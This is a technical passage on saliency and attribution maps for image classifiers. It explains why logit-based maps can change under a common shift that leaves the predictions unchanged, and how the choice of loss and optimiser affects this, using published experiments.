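Targeting the logit instead of the probability removes only the saturation caused by the softmax. Earlier layers can also saturate, and then the logit stops responding to the input.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. The same could happen in the three-region classifier if an earlier layer computed the face value from two eyes, as face = min(1, left eye + right eye). With each eye equal to 1, the sum is 2, so the face value is 1 and the cat's logit is still 6. Changing either eye slightly or covering one eye doesn't affect the logit, but covering both lowers it from 6 to 4. A gradient map of the logit would therefore give the eyes no importance, and so would occlusion with a square that covers one eye at a time.

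Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet by scaling the brightness of 30 random ImageNet photographs from zero to normal and recording the score of the top class. The probability levelled off in every case, usually at about a fifth of normal brightness, even for images whose final probability was well below 1. The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax alone could not explain the saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that gradients for important features are large early in training and flatten only once the network has learned those features well.

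The network labelled one of their images "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the highlighted pixels had not been supporting the prediction. The map was computed from the probability, whose gradient includes a factor shared by all pixels. That factor scales every pixel equally, so it cannot have moved the highlights off the camera. The cause must be the gradients of the logits or the way the contrast combines them, so a map of the logit would not necessarily have been better.

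In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured saturation in logits directly. For 2,500 ImageNet images, they tracked the logit of the labelled class along the path from an all-zero baseline to the full image. On average, the logit completed 90 percent of its rise after 28 percent of the path in Inception-v3, 38 percent in ResNet-50 and 49 percent in VGG-19.

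On the flat part of the path, the gradients for individual pixels stayed far from zero, but the pixels' effects largely cancelled, so the logit hardly moved. In Inception-v3, the attributions from the flat part were on average about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the part where the logit was rising. They also looked noisier and were worse at identifying the pixels whose removal changed the output. A plain gradient map of a logit uses only the gradient at the end of this path, which is usually on the flat part.

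The scale factor can therefore help integrated gradients. Miglani and colleagues point out that explaining the probability can reduce these noisy gradients when the probability is close to 1 on the flat part of the path. But if the probability levels off near 0.5, the factor is largest there and the noisy gradients get the most weight.

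## Two models with the same predictions can have different logit maps

Explaining the logit avoids the saturation that the softmax causes, but models with the same predictions can have different logit maps. The softmax is shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that amount varies from one image to another, it changes the logit maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that a logit map can take almost any form without changing the classifier's predictions.

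### Adding the same function to every logit

Let g(x) be any differentiable function of the image x, and build a second classifier whose logit for each class k is z_k(x) + g(x). Its probability for class c is

exp(z_c + g) / Σ_k exp(z_k + g) = e^g exp(z_c) / (e^g Σ_k exp(z_k)) = p_c

The factor e^g cancels in the softmax for any g, so the two classifiers give every image the same probabilities. Their cross-entropy losses are therefore the same, as are the gradients of the probabilities and losses. But the gradient of the logit for class c changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g. This adds the same map, which can have any pattern, to every class's logit map.

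The term ∇g also cancels in the contrast from the probability gradient. The rivals' shares add up to 1, so their average contains exactly one copy of ∇g, which is subtracted from the target's copy.

An ordinary linear layer can produce such a shift. Adding the same number to every class's weight for a feature makes g equal to that number times the feature's value. The table shows three such changes to the three-region classifier, all of which leave the cat's probability at 0.876 and the dog's at 0.118.

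| Change, for all three classes | Cat's logit map (fur, face, grass) | Dog's logit map | Car's logit map | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 6, 4, 1 |
| Grass weight raised from 1 to 7 | (3, 2, 7) | (3, 0, 7) | (0, 0, 7) | 12, 10, 7 |
| Fur weight lowered by 3 | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−3, 0, 1) | 3, 1, −2 |
| Every weight lowered by 4 | (−1, −2, −3) | (−1, −4, −3) | (−4, −4, −3) | −6, −8, −11 |

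With a grass weight of 7, grass becomes the most important region for "cat", although it still doesn't affect any prediction. Lowering the fur weight turns fur from evidence for cat and dog into evidence against car, and both descriptions fit the same predictions equally well.

In the last row, every region counts against the cat, but the classifier still predicts cat with the same confidence. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes this loss of sign in Grad-CAM and related methods. Because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, a large enough downward shift can erase regions it previously highlighted.

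Changing the attribution method does not help if the target is still the logit. With the grass weight at 7, covering the grass lowers the cat's logit by 7 instead of 1, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros attributes 7 out of 12 to grass instead of 1 out of 6.

### The argument against logits

One can set out the case against logit maps as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a prediction should depend only on what the model predicts.
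2. Two models can make the same predictions for every image and still have different logit maps.
3. Logit maps therefore do not explain predictions.

The proof above shows that two models can make the same predictions but have different logit maps. Requiring the maps to match is a version of what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which says that if two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, their attributions should be identical. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't mention how the network computes the output. They add that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so training could reach either of two sets of weights that give the same function, and an explanation should not depend on which. Lerma and Lucas apply this concern to logits, warning that two training runs could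 end with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients.

Implementation invariance rules out logits only if we assume that the classifier's output is its list of probabilities. If the output is the list of logits, then the original classifier and the one with a grass weight of 7 compute different functions, 6 and 12 for the same cat, and their maps ought to differ. Sundararajan and colleagues make the assumption by defining the function to be explained as one with values between 0 and 1. It is reasonable for a standard classifier, since the label, the reported confidence and the training loss all stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. It would fail if another program used the raw logits, for example to reject images whose highest logit falls below a threshold.

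Predictions do not fully determine a logit map, but the map can still contain information about them. In every row of the table, subtracting the dog's map from the cat's gives (0, 2, 0), so the maps for all the classes together show what separates one class from another. But the shift makes a single class's map hard to interpret alone.

### Explaining the computation instead

One can also reject the first premise. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result, and an explanation of how each works should describe the difference.

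*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) treats a method as unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions. It derives this rule from an explicit assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The sorting programs are a counterexample to that assumption. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) takes the opposite position, that the steps of an explanation should match the model's own mechanisms and not just its inputs and outputs.

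By that standard, the cat's logit map of (3, 2, 7) is accurate, because the modified classifier multiplies grass by 7 where the original multiplied it by 1. But the map leaves out part of the mechanism: grass also adds 7 to the other logits, and the softmax then cancels the addition. A record of every calculation would include the cancellation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a record is always available, and even amounts to a proof that the network gives that output, but is rarely concise or illuminating. A useful account of the mechanism has to leave some calculations out, but a single logit map selects poorly when it keeps a large term and omits the step that cancels it.

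The omission matters most to someone using logit maps to look for shortcuts. Evidence that only some classes share, such as fur, affects predictions, but evidence that all classes share equally never does. The two kinds look the same in the cat's logit map. A user who saw grass ranked first might spend weeks collecting photographs of cats indoors to fix a dependence that the classifier does not have.

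How much this matters in practice depends on the shifts in real networks. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, found such shifts in ImageNet classifiers. Making an image brighter or sharper moves the logits up or down together, although the loss does not encourage this. Someone can also introduce a shift on purpose, and Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed that the weakness can be exploited in a real pretrained network.

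### Logits as a model of the images

If logit maps can look like anything, it is puzzling that they so often highlight the object. The answer that Srinivas and Fleuret give starts from an idea in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. There, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use a classifier's logits to define a probability density over images and classes together:

p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

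The constant Z makes p(x, c) sum to 1 over all images and classes. Computing Z is not feasible because it requires summing over every possible image, but its value is the same for all images and classes. Summing p(x, c) over the classes gives a density for the image alone, p(x) = Σ_k exp(z_k(x)) / Z. Dividing p(x, c) by p(x) gives back the softmax.

The predictions are therefore the same as before, but the logits now also determine how likely each image is. Adding a shift g(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the density of image x by e^g(x), apart from a change in the normalizing constant Z. In the classifier with a grass weight of 7, an image with more grass counts as much more likely, whatever its class.

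Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes Z and splits the logit map in two:

∇z_c = ∇log p_c + ∇log p(x)

The predictions determine the first term, and any shift changes only the second. For the cat in the original example, the first term is about (0.018, 0.249, 0) and the second is about (2.982, 1.751, 1), so most of the logit map comes from the density of the image. Raising the grass weight to 7 changes only the last number of the second term, from 1 to 7.

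The sum of the two terms is also the gradient of log p(x | c), the density of images within class c, because p(x | c) differs from p(x, c) only by a factor that does not depend on the image. Under this interpretation, a pixel has a large value in the cat's logit map if changing it would make the photograph more or less typical of cat photographs, whether or not the pixel helps to tell cats from dogs. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that logit maps look sensible when this hidden density resembles the real distribution of photographs in each class.

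### Testing the density explanation

To test the proposal, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They made the hidden density match the data better in some versions and worse in others.

For a better match they added score matching to the cross-entropy loss. This technique brings the gradient of a model's log-density closer to that of the data's log-density. Nobody knows the latter gradient, but a standard result replaces the objective with one that needs only the model. For an image of class t, the quantity to minimise is

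(sum of the second derivatives of z_t with respect to each pixel) + ½ ‖∇z_t‖²

The squared gradient is smallest where the logit is flat, and the second derivatives are negative where the logit curves downwards. Training therefore pushes the logit towards a local peak at each real image, with lower values for slightly altered versions of the image. Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated their sum by adding random noise to the image and measuring the average change in the logit. They also added a small term that kept training stable.

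To make the match worse, they used "anti-score-matching", which increases the sum of the second derivatives up to a fixed limit, so real images tend to lie in valleys. Another version penalised only large gradients.

They checked the hidden densities by changing random inputs step by step to raise a class's logit. A separately trained classifier then labelled the results. The GAN-test score is the percentage of results that it assigned to the intended class. Researchers first used this score for GANs, a type of image generator.

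| Training | Accuracy on test images | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only (baseline) | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With a gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

Similarly, the logit maps were noisiest after anti-score-matching and showed the objects most clearly after score matching or the gradient penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret also ran a pixel-perturbation test. They replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in each map with the image's mean value and recorded how often the network still gave the right label. If a map is good, replacing these pixels should have little effect on accuracy. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty did best on this test, and the one with anti-score-matching did worst.

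Those networks might have tolerated the missing pixels better. To rule this out, the researchers used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace, but tested only the baseline network on the altered images. The maps ranked in a similar order, and those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the baseline's own maps at identifying pixels the baseline didn't need.

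The results fit the proposal, but the success of borrowed maps casts doubt on the test. A map from another network contains no direct information about how the baseline works. If it scores higher than the baseline's own map, the test may mostly measure how well a map locates the object in the photograph.

The gradient penalty also had a higher GAN-test score than score matching, although it does not aim to match any density. Srinivas and Fleuret found this surprising and did not explain it. Both methods may help because they make the logits change more smoothly from one image to the next, in which case the hidden density would be less important than Srinivas and Fleuret suppose. Score matching was sensitive to its settings. Compared with the baseline, 13 of the 20 combinations they tried had a higher GAN-test score, 7 had a lower one, and all 20 were less accurate.

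A more basic limitation is that retraining changed the networks' predictions as well as their hidden densities. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points, so the four networks differed in more than their shifts. The experiment cannot show whether the maps improved because of the density or because the networks had learned to tell the classes apart differently.

Evidence about ordinary networks is less favourable to the proposal. In the same experiments, the baseline modelled the distribution of photographs poorly, assigning a higher density to noisy images than to real ones. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared logit gradients with gradients of the log-density estimated by diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The two looked quite different for standard classifiers. Training the classifiers to be less sensitive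 to small changes in the image made the two more alike, but beyond a certain level of robustness both the similarity and the accuracy declined. The density reading therefore suits moderately robust networks better than the standard networks people usually want to explain.

Srinivas and colleagues also revised the explanation, and now consider the important factor to be the part of an image that distinguishes the classes rather than the distribution of whole images. If the background is independent of the class, it adds the same gradient to every class's log-density. In an ideal classifier, this shared gradient cancels from the gradient of log p_c, just as ∇g does. A logit map that matched the true density within a class would still include the background. However, their theorem concerns log-probabilities and their experiments used logits, so the experiments do not test this difference directly.

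Standard logit maps may be less sensible than they appear. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used four image benchmarks to test the assumption that large logit gradients mark the features a classifier needs for its task. They report that the gradients of standard models may "grossly violate" this assumption.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients or, if they must use them, to do so only with networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. The shift argument supports caution about any single logit map, but the recommendation to retrain is based on the weaker part of the evidence. Retraining also replaces the classifier that someone wanted to understand with a different and, in these experiments, less accurate one.

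### Loss gradients can be unreliable too

The shift does not affect gradients of the cross-entropy loss. If t is the correct class, the loss gradient is −∇p_t / p_t, so its map differs from the probability map only in sign and overall scale. However, Srinivas and Fleuret show in an appendix that loss gradients can also change greatly while the loss barely changes.

Their construction adds a ripple, ε sin(mx), with small height ε and high frequency m. The ripple changes the loss by at most ε, but its slope can be as large as mε. In the three-region example, the loss for "cat" is about 0.133, and its gradient is about −0.018 for fur and −0.249 for the face. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000 × fur) raises the loss only to about 0.134, but it changes the gradient for fur to about 0.54. That is larger in magnitude than the gradient for the face, and its positive sign makes fur appear to count against "cat".

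A shift leaves every prediction exactly as it was, whereas a ripple changes the predictions slightly, so the ripple does not violate implementation invariance. Ripples are a problem for plain gradients with any target score, including the logit, but other attribution methods can handle them. Integrated gradients and occlusion measure changes over a larger distance, from zero fur to the full value, and the ripple would alter fur's attribution by less than 0.001. Shifts are a problem for the logit under any method. Even integrated gradients and occlusion would give the full 7 to grass in the shifted classifier if their target were the logit.

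Confident predictions make the ripple problem worse because they shrink the loss gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities, such as those left by random variation in training, can then easily outweigh that gradient. In the classifier with all weights multiplied by 5, the loss gradient for the face is only about 0.00045. A ripple with a height of one millionth and the same frequency as before can have a slope of 0.001, more than twice as large. If the same ripple were added to the cat's logit instead, it would be negligible beside the face's gradient of 10.

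## What cross-entropy training fixes and what it leaves free

Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so it determines the differences between logits but not their mean. The initial weights and the update rule still affect that mean.

### Why the class weights keep their sum

For an image whose correct class is t, let y_k be 1 for class t and 0 for every other class. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

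L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is −y_k, and the derivative of the second is p_k. Therefore

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

The probabilities and the y_k each add up to 1, so these derivatives add up to zero. In the three-region classifier, if the correct label is cat, they are about −0.124 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for car.

Since z_k = w_k · h + b_k, the gradient with respect to w_k is (p_k − y_k)h. These gradients also sum to zero across classes, so gradient descent leaves the sum of the class weight vectors, Σ_k w_k, at its starting value. This holds for any set of images and any number of steps, whether or not the earlier layers are training too.

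Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived this result in *Neural Mechanics* from a more general principle. If some change to the weights never affects the loss, gradient descent with very small steps conserves a corresponding quantity. For the softmax, the change is adding the same number to every class's weight for a feature, and the conserved quantity is the sum of those weights. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) proved the result in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* for steps of ordinary size, with or without momentum (averaging each gradient with earlier ones).

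Because the sum is conserved, a shift present at the start survives training. Suppose two copies of the three-region classifier differ only in their grass weights, which are 6 higher for every class in the second copy. They give the same probabilities, so they have the same loss gradients. If they train on the same images in the same order, they take identical steps. However long they train, they make the same predictions and their grass weights still differ by 6.

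The starting shift is usually small. Training normally begins with independent random weights centred on zero. With 1,000 classes, the mean class vector is typically about 3 percent as long as a single class vector, because random values largely cancel. An image's mean logit is the mean class vector multiplied by the image's features, plus a constant. If the mean class vector is close to zero, the mean logit hardly varies between images and adds almost nothing to a logit map.

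Weight decay, a widely used technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes the shift smaller still. The loss gradients do not affect the sum, so nothing counteracts the shrinkage and the sum decays exponentially towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, each step multiplies the sum by 0.99999, which halves it after about 69,000 steps, or 14 passes through ImageNet in batches of 256 images. Kunin and colleagues measured these sums in the last layer of a VGG-16 during training on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and the curves matched the predicted exponentials almost perfectly. With very high momentum the sums oscillated, as the theory also predicted.

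Li and colleagues describe the result of such training in a simplified model that treats the features as free variables and has equally many images of each class. With weight decay on the weights and features, the class vectors that minimize the loss have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and they add up to zero. If weight decay does not apply to the biases, they can share any common value. This value does not affect the maps discussed here, since a constant has no gradient and cancels when an image is compared with a baseline.

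The loss therefore leaves the shift undetermined, but training by gradient descent with weight decay produces logits whose mean is close to zero. Real networks can still depart from this. Teterwak and colleagues found that brightening an image moves an ImageNet classifier's logits together, which implies that its class vectors did not add up to exactly zero.

### Why adaptive optimisers are different

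Many networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights with small gradients take relatively larger steps. The averaged gradients still add up to zero across classes, but after the division the steps generally do not.

At Adam's first step, each gradient is divided by its own size, so only its sign matters. The table shows what happens to the fur weights in the three-region classifier after one image labelled "cat":

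| | Cat | Dog | Car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 1 | 3.124 | 2.882 | −0.006 | 6 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 5.9 |

Adam lowers car's weight as much as dog's, although car's gradient is about 20 times smaller. With 1,000 classes, one weight would rise and each of the other 999 would fall by the same amount. Later steps are more complicated, but the loss does not reverse a drift in the sum.

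The resulting shift can be large. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained language models with 125 to 760 million parameters, whose classes are the words and word fragments that could come next. After training with Adam, the mean of the class vectors was 63 to 82 percent as long as a typical class vector. When they replaced Adam's separate running averages of squared gradients with their mean over all classes, which makes the steps add up to zero again, the figure fell to between 1 and 3 percent.

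They attribute the drift to differences in word frequency, because the average squared gradient for a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. ImageNet has similar numbers of images in each class, so this cause should be weaker there. The measurements show that Adam can create a large shift, but not how large it is in image classifiers.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that this drift destabilised some of their long training runs. It would have been harmless in exact arithmetic, but large logits leave fewer digits for representing the differences between them. An engineer may therefore want to control the shift for numerical reasons, but even a network that trained without trouble may have a shift large enough to alter its logit maps.

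### Why confidence keeps growing

Training can leave the common level of the logits where it started, but it usually keeps increasing the differences between them. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit, p_t − 1, is negative for any finite logits, so raising z_t relative to the others always lowers the loss. If a network already classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its last-layer weights by a number above 1 widens every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimizes it.

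The growth slows as the model becomes confident. In the three-region classifier, the derivative for cat is −0.124 with the original weights and −0.000045 with weights five times as large. At log-odds of m, the size of the derivative is about exp(−m). If the features are fixed and m rises at a rate proportional to this size, m grows with the logarithm of training time, so cutting the remaining probability of error tenfold takes about ten times as many steps in total.

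Weight decay eventually stops the growth by penalising large weights. In the simplified model that Li and colleagues analyse, the logits settle at fixed values. Label smoothing also stops the growth, by replacing the correct class's target of 1 with a slightly lower number such as 0.9 and dividing the rest among the other classes. With a target of 0.9, the derivative p_k − y_k reaches zero when the correct class's probability is 0.9. Without such limits, continued training can affect the maps as multiplying the weights by five does, making logit gradients larger and probability gradients smaller.

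### Should an explanation match the loss?

Lerma and Lucas use the loss to argue for explaining probabilities. When c is the correct class, the derivative of the loss with respect to an input x is

∂L/∂x = −(1/p_c) ∂p_c/∂x

The probability of the correct class therefore carries the input's whole effect on the loss. The other probabilities add nothing. Written in terms of logits, the same derivative is

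∂L/∂x = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∂z_k/∂x

which requires the gradients of all the logits. Lerma and Lucas interpret a fall in the loss as a gain in information about the correct class, and they want an attribution to measure how much each input contributes to that gain.

The algebra is correct except in one later equation, which gives the derivative of p_c as minus the derivative of exp(L). Since p_c = exp(−L), it should be the derivative of exp(−L). For the face in the three-region classifier, the printed equation would give 0.284 instead of 0.218. The error doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

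More seriously, the argument does not single out the probability, because any strictly increasing function of p_c also carries the whole effect on the loss. The logarithm of the probability matches the loss even better. Its gradient is exactly minus the loss gradient, while the probability's gradient has to be multiplied by 1/p_c to get the same result. Lerma and Lucas recognise this and suggest the log-probability as a third option, but in preliminary tests they found that its maps rarely looked different from the probability's.

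The match also depends on the label. Lerma and Lucas consider only correctly classified images, to separate prediction errors from explanation errors. If the three-region classifier predicts "cat" for a picture labelled "dog", the loss depends on the probability of dog, so matching the loss gives no reason to explain the probability of cat. Yet wrong predictions are often the ones users most want to understand. With label smoothing, every class has a nonzero target, so no single probability determines the loss, even when the prediction is right.

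It is also unclear why the training loss should decide what to explain. Two networks trained with different losses could compute the same function, and matching the loss might then require different target scores for each, although Lerma and Lucas also object to explanations that differ between equivalent models. Binary cross-entropy sums a term for every class, so neither the logit nor the probability of a single class captures the whole effect on the loss. If the target had to match the loss, a network trained this way would have no suitable score for a single class, even though its logits are better defined than those of a softmax network.

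The argument is strongest when the question is about the loss itself, such as which pixels would reduce the training error. Someone asking this has a further reason to explain the loss, which doesn't apply when asking what the network uses as evidence for "cat".

### How binary cross-entropy removes the freedom

Binary cross-entropy compares each logit with zero instead of with the other logits. Its derivative is σ(z_k) − y_k, which depends on that class's logit alone. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes the loss:

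| Logits for cat, dog and car | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 (original) | 0.13 | 5.33 |
| 12, 10, 7 (grass weight raised to 7) | 0.13 | 17.00 |
| 0.96, −1.04, −4.04 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The last row shows the lowest binary cross-entropy that a common shift can achieve for this image. The original logits give a high binary cross-entropy because the sigmoid turns the dog logit of 4 into a probability of 0.98, even though the picture shows a cat. Li and colleagues say that cross-entropy measures relative scores and binary cross-entropy measures absolute ones. In their simplified model, a single value of the common bias also minimises binary cross-entropy.

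The sigmoid is invertible, with z = log(σ(z) / (1 − σ(z))), so two sigmoid classifiers that give the same probabilities for every image must also have the same logits. Their logit maps then agree under any attribution method that depends only on the function the model computes, such as integrated gradients or occlusion. The argument that equivalent models can have different logit maps therefore does not apply to sigmoid classifiers.

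The choice between a logit and a probability also matters less. For a sigmoid output,

∇σ(z_c) = σ(z_c)(1 − σ(z_c)) ∇z_c

With a sigmoid output, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by a positive factor shared by all pixels, with no contrast with other classes. The two gradient maps for a given image therefore differ only in scale. The factor shrinks when the probability is close to 0 or 1, so the logit is better for comparing maps across images. Integrated gradients can give different maps for the two scores because the factor changes along the path from the baseline.

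With two classes and a single output, the logit map already contrasts the two classes, as *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. With more classes, each output separates its class from everything else in the training data. If that data contains cats, dogs and cars, fur may still count as evidence for "cat" because it rules out cars. The map for "cat" shows the evidence for that class, but may not explain why the cat output was higher than the dog output.

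Even a fixed level may not be a natural one. With 1,000 equally common classes, each output should average 0.001, which corresponds to a logit of about −6.9. If the bias does not produce this offset, the weights must, and many of them may become negative. Giving correct classes 999 times as much weight in the loss moves the neutral level to zero. The sign of a feature's contribution can therefore depend on how engineers balanced the classes in the loss.

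An additional penalty can also remove this freedom while keeping the softmax. Many developers of language models use one called z-loss, which Chen and colleagues describe as a standard safeguard against growing logits. It adds λ(log Σ_k exp(z_k))² to the cross-entropy, typically with λ = 0.0001. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the sum inside the logarithm, so the loss now depends on that constant. The penalty is zero when the exponentials add up to 1, and each logit then equals the logarithm of its probability.

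### The same backbone with two probes

If the shift spoils logit maps in practice, replacing cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy should improve them. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, tested this without retraining whole networks. They froze the layers of pretrained networks that compute the features (the backbone) and trained linear classifiers, called probes, on those features, one with each loss. They then compared the maps for the probes' logits.

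Most of the backbones were ResNet-50s. Three were trained on unlabelled images, one each with DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL. A fourth, CLIP, was trained on images with captions, and a fifth on labelled images.

Gairola and colleagues scored the maps using a three-by-three grid of images from nine different classes. They computed a map for each class and measured the share of its positive values that fell on the correct image. An evenly spread map would score about 11 percent. Maps that distinguish between classes score higher, which suits the question, but the score excludes negative values, so a shift that changes signs can change it a lot.

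They first demonstrated the problem with two probes that differed only by a vector added to every class's weights. The probes gave identical predictions and had the same cross-entropy, but their layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps for the class "bighorn" looked very different, with localisation scores of 65.7 and 11.9 percent. This confirms that a shift alone can ruin a map on a real backbone. The researchers constructed the pair, so we can't tell from it whether ordinary training produces such a shift.

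The main experiment compared probes that they had trained separately. With LRP, binary cross-entropy did much better on every backbone:

| Backbone | Localisation, cross-entropy probe | Localisation, binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| Trained with labels | 9% | 32% |

The two probes' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on the four backbones other than CLIP. Localisation also improved with integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the image. The gains were similarly large for B-cos networks, which are designed so that their weights can be used as an explanation.

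On vision transformers, the gains depended on the attribution method. A method that passes relevance back through the attention layers improved by 4 to 16 points, while attention rollout improved by less than 5. As Gairola and colleagues describe it, attention rollout only multiplies matrices inside the frozen backbone, so a new probe should not affect its maps. Differences of a few points may therefore have another source, such as the choice of images, since the researchers built each model's grids from the images it classified most confidently.

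Grad-CAM and gradient times input were exceptions, as neither improved consistently on standard backbones trained without labels. Under binary cross-entropy, Grad-CAM maps became more spread out with MoCov2 and BYOL but more compact with DINO. Gairola and colleagues suggest that gradients in standard networks are too noisy for gradient times input, and that Grad-CAM tends to highlight the background on backbones trained without labels. Both methods improved on the ResNet-50 trained with labels, gradient times input from 10 to 18 percent and Grad-CAM from 16 to 42 percent.

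The Grad-CAM exception suggests that the shift is not the whole explanation. When a linear probe uses the average of each final feature map, Grad-CAM's weight for that map is the class's weight for the feature, up to a constant. A shift in the probe's weights therefore enters the attribution map directly, without passing through the backbone. If removing this shift were the main benefit of binary cross-entropy, Grad-CAM should have been among the methods that improved most reliably.

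Binary cross-entropy showed a weaker benefit on pixel deletion, which removes the least important pixels first, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's test, than on localisation. On standard backbones, it helped consistently only with LRP, and results with the other methods were mixed. The probe that put more of its map on the right image therefore did not always better identify the pixels it didn't need.

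Changing the probe's architecture also improved localisation. With the DINO backbone and integrated gradients, replacing a linear probe with a three-layer B-cos probe raised the score from 70 to 89 percent. Both probes were trained with binary cross-entropy, so neither had the freedom softmax allows to add the same constant to every logit without changing the loss. The gain must have come from something else, perhaps better separation of the classes.

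Gairola and colleagues offer the shift only as a hypothesis, but their training set-up makes it plausible. They trained the probes with Adam and no weight decay, so nothing kept the sum of the class weights constant or shrank it. A batch of 256 images also leaves at least 744 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes without an example. The features of a standard ResNet-50 are never negative, so for every active feature, Adam's first step lowers the weights of all those missing classes by the full learning rate. This would start the average class vector drifting downwards, which could turn positive contributions negative. However, Gairola and colleagues do not report the size of the average vector in the trained probes.

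### A second head for drawing maps

Oh and Noh use binary cross-entropy and keep the original classifier. They copy the final part of a pretrained network, give the copy new weights and train it with sigmoid outputs, while the backbone and the original softmax head stay frozen. The sigmoid head supplies the attribution map. The softmax head still chooses the class, so classification accuracy cannot change.

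A drawback of this arrangement, which accuracy does not measure, is that the map explains the sigmoid head's output while the label comes from the softmax head. Both heads use the same features, but they can weight them differently, and the sigmoid head may not even give its highest score to the predicted class. The map can therefore help locate the object even if it does not faithfully explain the prediction.

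Oh and Noh tested the method on photographs of 200 kinds of bird and 196 models of car. They multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the parts the map scores low, and measured how far the class score fell on average. A smaller fall suggests that the map kept the relevant evidence. They tried five methods from the Grad-CAM family on two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

The sigmoid head reduced the average drop in 17 of the 20 comparisons, often by a wide margin. For Grad-CAM on car photographs, the drop fell from 56.1 to 10.0 percent with VGG-16 and from 29.5 to 3.7 percent with ResNet-50. It rose in the other three comparisons, all with VGG-16. On birds, it rose from 31.1 to 34.0 percent for Grad-CAM++ and from 37.2 to 41.6 percent for Layer-CAM, both variants of Grad-CAM. On cars, it rose from 31.5 to 43.6 percent for CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor, which combines the feature maps using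 the class's own weights. Oh and Noh call the reversals minor and do not mention the one for CAM, which is the largest. On a second measure, the share of images whose class score rose after masking, the sigmoid head did slightly worse in two of the 20 comparisons.

They also tested how well the maps located objects in ImageNet. A result counted as correct if the network predicted the right class and a box drawn around the map's bright area overlapped sufficiently with the true box. To draw the maps, Oh and Noh set the sigmoid head's negative weights to zero, and in an appendix they report what happened when they kept them:

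| Network and method | Softmax head | Sigmoid head, all weights | Sigmoid head, positive weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 43.13% | 40.12% | 43.14% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.04% | 43.24% | 44.68% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 47.69% | 39.82% | 49.44% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.14% | 41.11% | 40.34% |

The full method clearly raised the score in two of these four cases, left one unchanged and lowered one. On a third network, InceptionV3, it raised CAM's score by 2 points and lowered Grad-CAM's by 0.9.

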